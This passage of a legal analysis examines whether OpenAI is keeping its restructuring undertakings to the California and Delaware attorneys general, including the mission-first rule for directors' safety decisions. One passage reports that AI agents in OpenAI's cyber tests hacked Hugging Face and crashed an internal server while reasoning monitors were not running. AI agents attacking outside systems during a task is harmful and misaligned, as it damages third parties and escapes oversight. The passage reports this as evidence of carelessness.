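The agreements also change the standing of OpenAI's 2018 charter and its undated pledge of safety research. The California text requires the company to publish the charter, which it describes as containing the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". Delaware's list makes using those principles part of the commitment.

An attorney general could therefore argue that the research pledge is now part of a bargain with consideration on both sides. OpenAI would answer that in California it promised only to publish the charter, and that a principle guides decisions without requiring any particular amount of work. The Delaware wording is better for the attorney general, but "using the principles" is still much weaker than a promise to carry out each sentence. A company that published the charter but did no safety research would have trouble under either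 text, while one that did some research, but less than its critics wanted, would probably be safe.

### Putting the mission first

Under the most ambitious term, the company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. J&J had accepted a similar limit on its earnout decisions, and a remark by its finance chief counted against it. An attorney general would look for the same kind of evidence, such as minutes or messages in which directors weighed a launch date or a rival's progress against a safety measure.

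Read literally, the California text provides only that the company's certificate of incorporation *contains* this rule. The certificate does contain it, so OpenAI could argue that it has performed and that a director who ignores the rule breaks company law, not the agreement. A judge might reject that argument, since Bonta would hardly have bargained for a rule that nobody had to obey. Still, an attorney general would be wise to plead violations of both the agreement and company law.

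In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers who had called the restructuring a major loss for the public, assessed 20 undertakings and described none as plainly broken. It rated five as compliant, eight as presumably compliant and three as "potentially noncompliant", including the rule about the mission and the duty to give the nonprofit resources. It rated the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

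The critics' main evidence is the hack of Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on those tests. The critics also found no sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

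These facts suggest carelessness, perhaps serious carelessness. They are weaker evidence of a breach of the term, which governs what directors consider. The published account does not show that the June and July decisions reached a director, or that anyone made them to save money. A director who considered only the mission could still have misjudged the danger.

OpenAI's side comes largely from testimony in Musk's trial. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, said that it had twice formally asked to delay a model, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. His testimony is good evidence that the committee has real power, but he gave no reasons or dates that would let an outsider judge how well the committee used it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit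 makes grants. The critics say this description ignores the commitments OpenAI made in the agreements, and they worry that people inside OpenAI appear to see the nonprofit in a way that doesn't match them. Taylor may only have been giving a loose answer to a question about research staff. After the hack, OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

The attorneys general do not appear to have accused OpenAI of breaking the agreements. But according to *OpenAI Report Card*, Bonta's office has announced an investigation of the hack, and in October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

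### What a court could find, and on what proof

| Undertaking | Proof that OpenAI had not performed | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board | The membership of the two boards after one year | Performed on 9 September |
| A public report at least annually | No report, or one that says nothing about progress | Not yet published in September |
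| 21 days' notice of major changes | A change that took effect without notice | No such change known |
| A contract giving the safety committee a right of approval | No contract, or one that lets the company overrule the committee | OpenAI has not published the terms |
| Reasonable resources for the nonprofit | A request from the nonprofit that the company refused | Critics found no staff dedicated to oversight |
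| Continued measures to protect teenagers and others | Measures that OpenAI dropped without replacing them | New measures, but also lawsuits calling them inadequate |
| Only the mission counts in directors' safety decisions | Records of directors weighing profit | Disputed |

An outsider could check the first two rows from public documents. OpenAI or the attorneys general hold the evidence for most of the others, and only the attorneys general have a clear right to ask for it. By its own terms, the California memorandum applies only to the parties, so a member of the public would struggle to sue on it even with proof.

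The regular meetings should make it easier for the attorneys general to avoid Musk's mistake. Every quarter, they can ask what the safety committee has reviewed and what resources the nonprofit has requested, and they can propose a date for anything that seems slow. But the meetings also weaken one excuse for delay, because an official who has heard OpenAI's account four times a year could not easily tell a judge in 2032 that the company had changed too gradually for anyone to notice.
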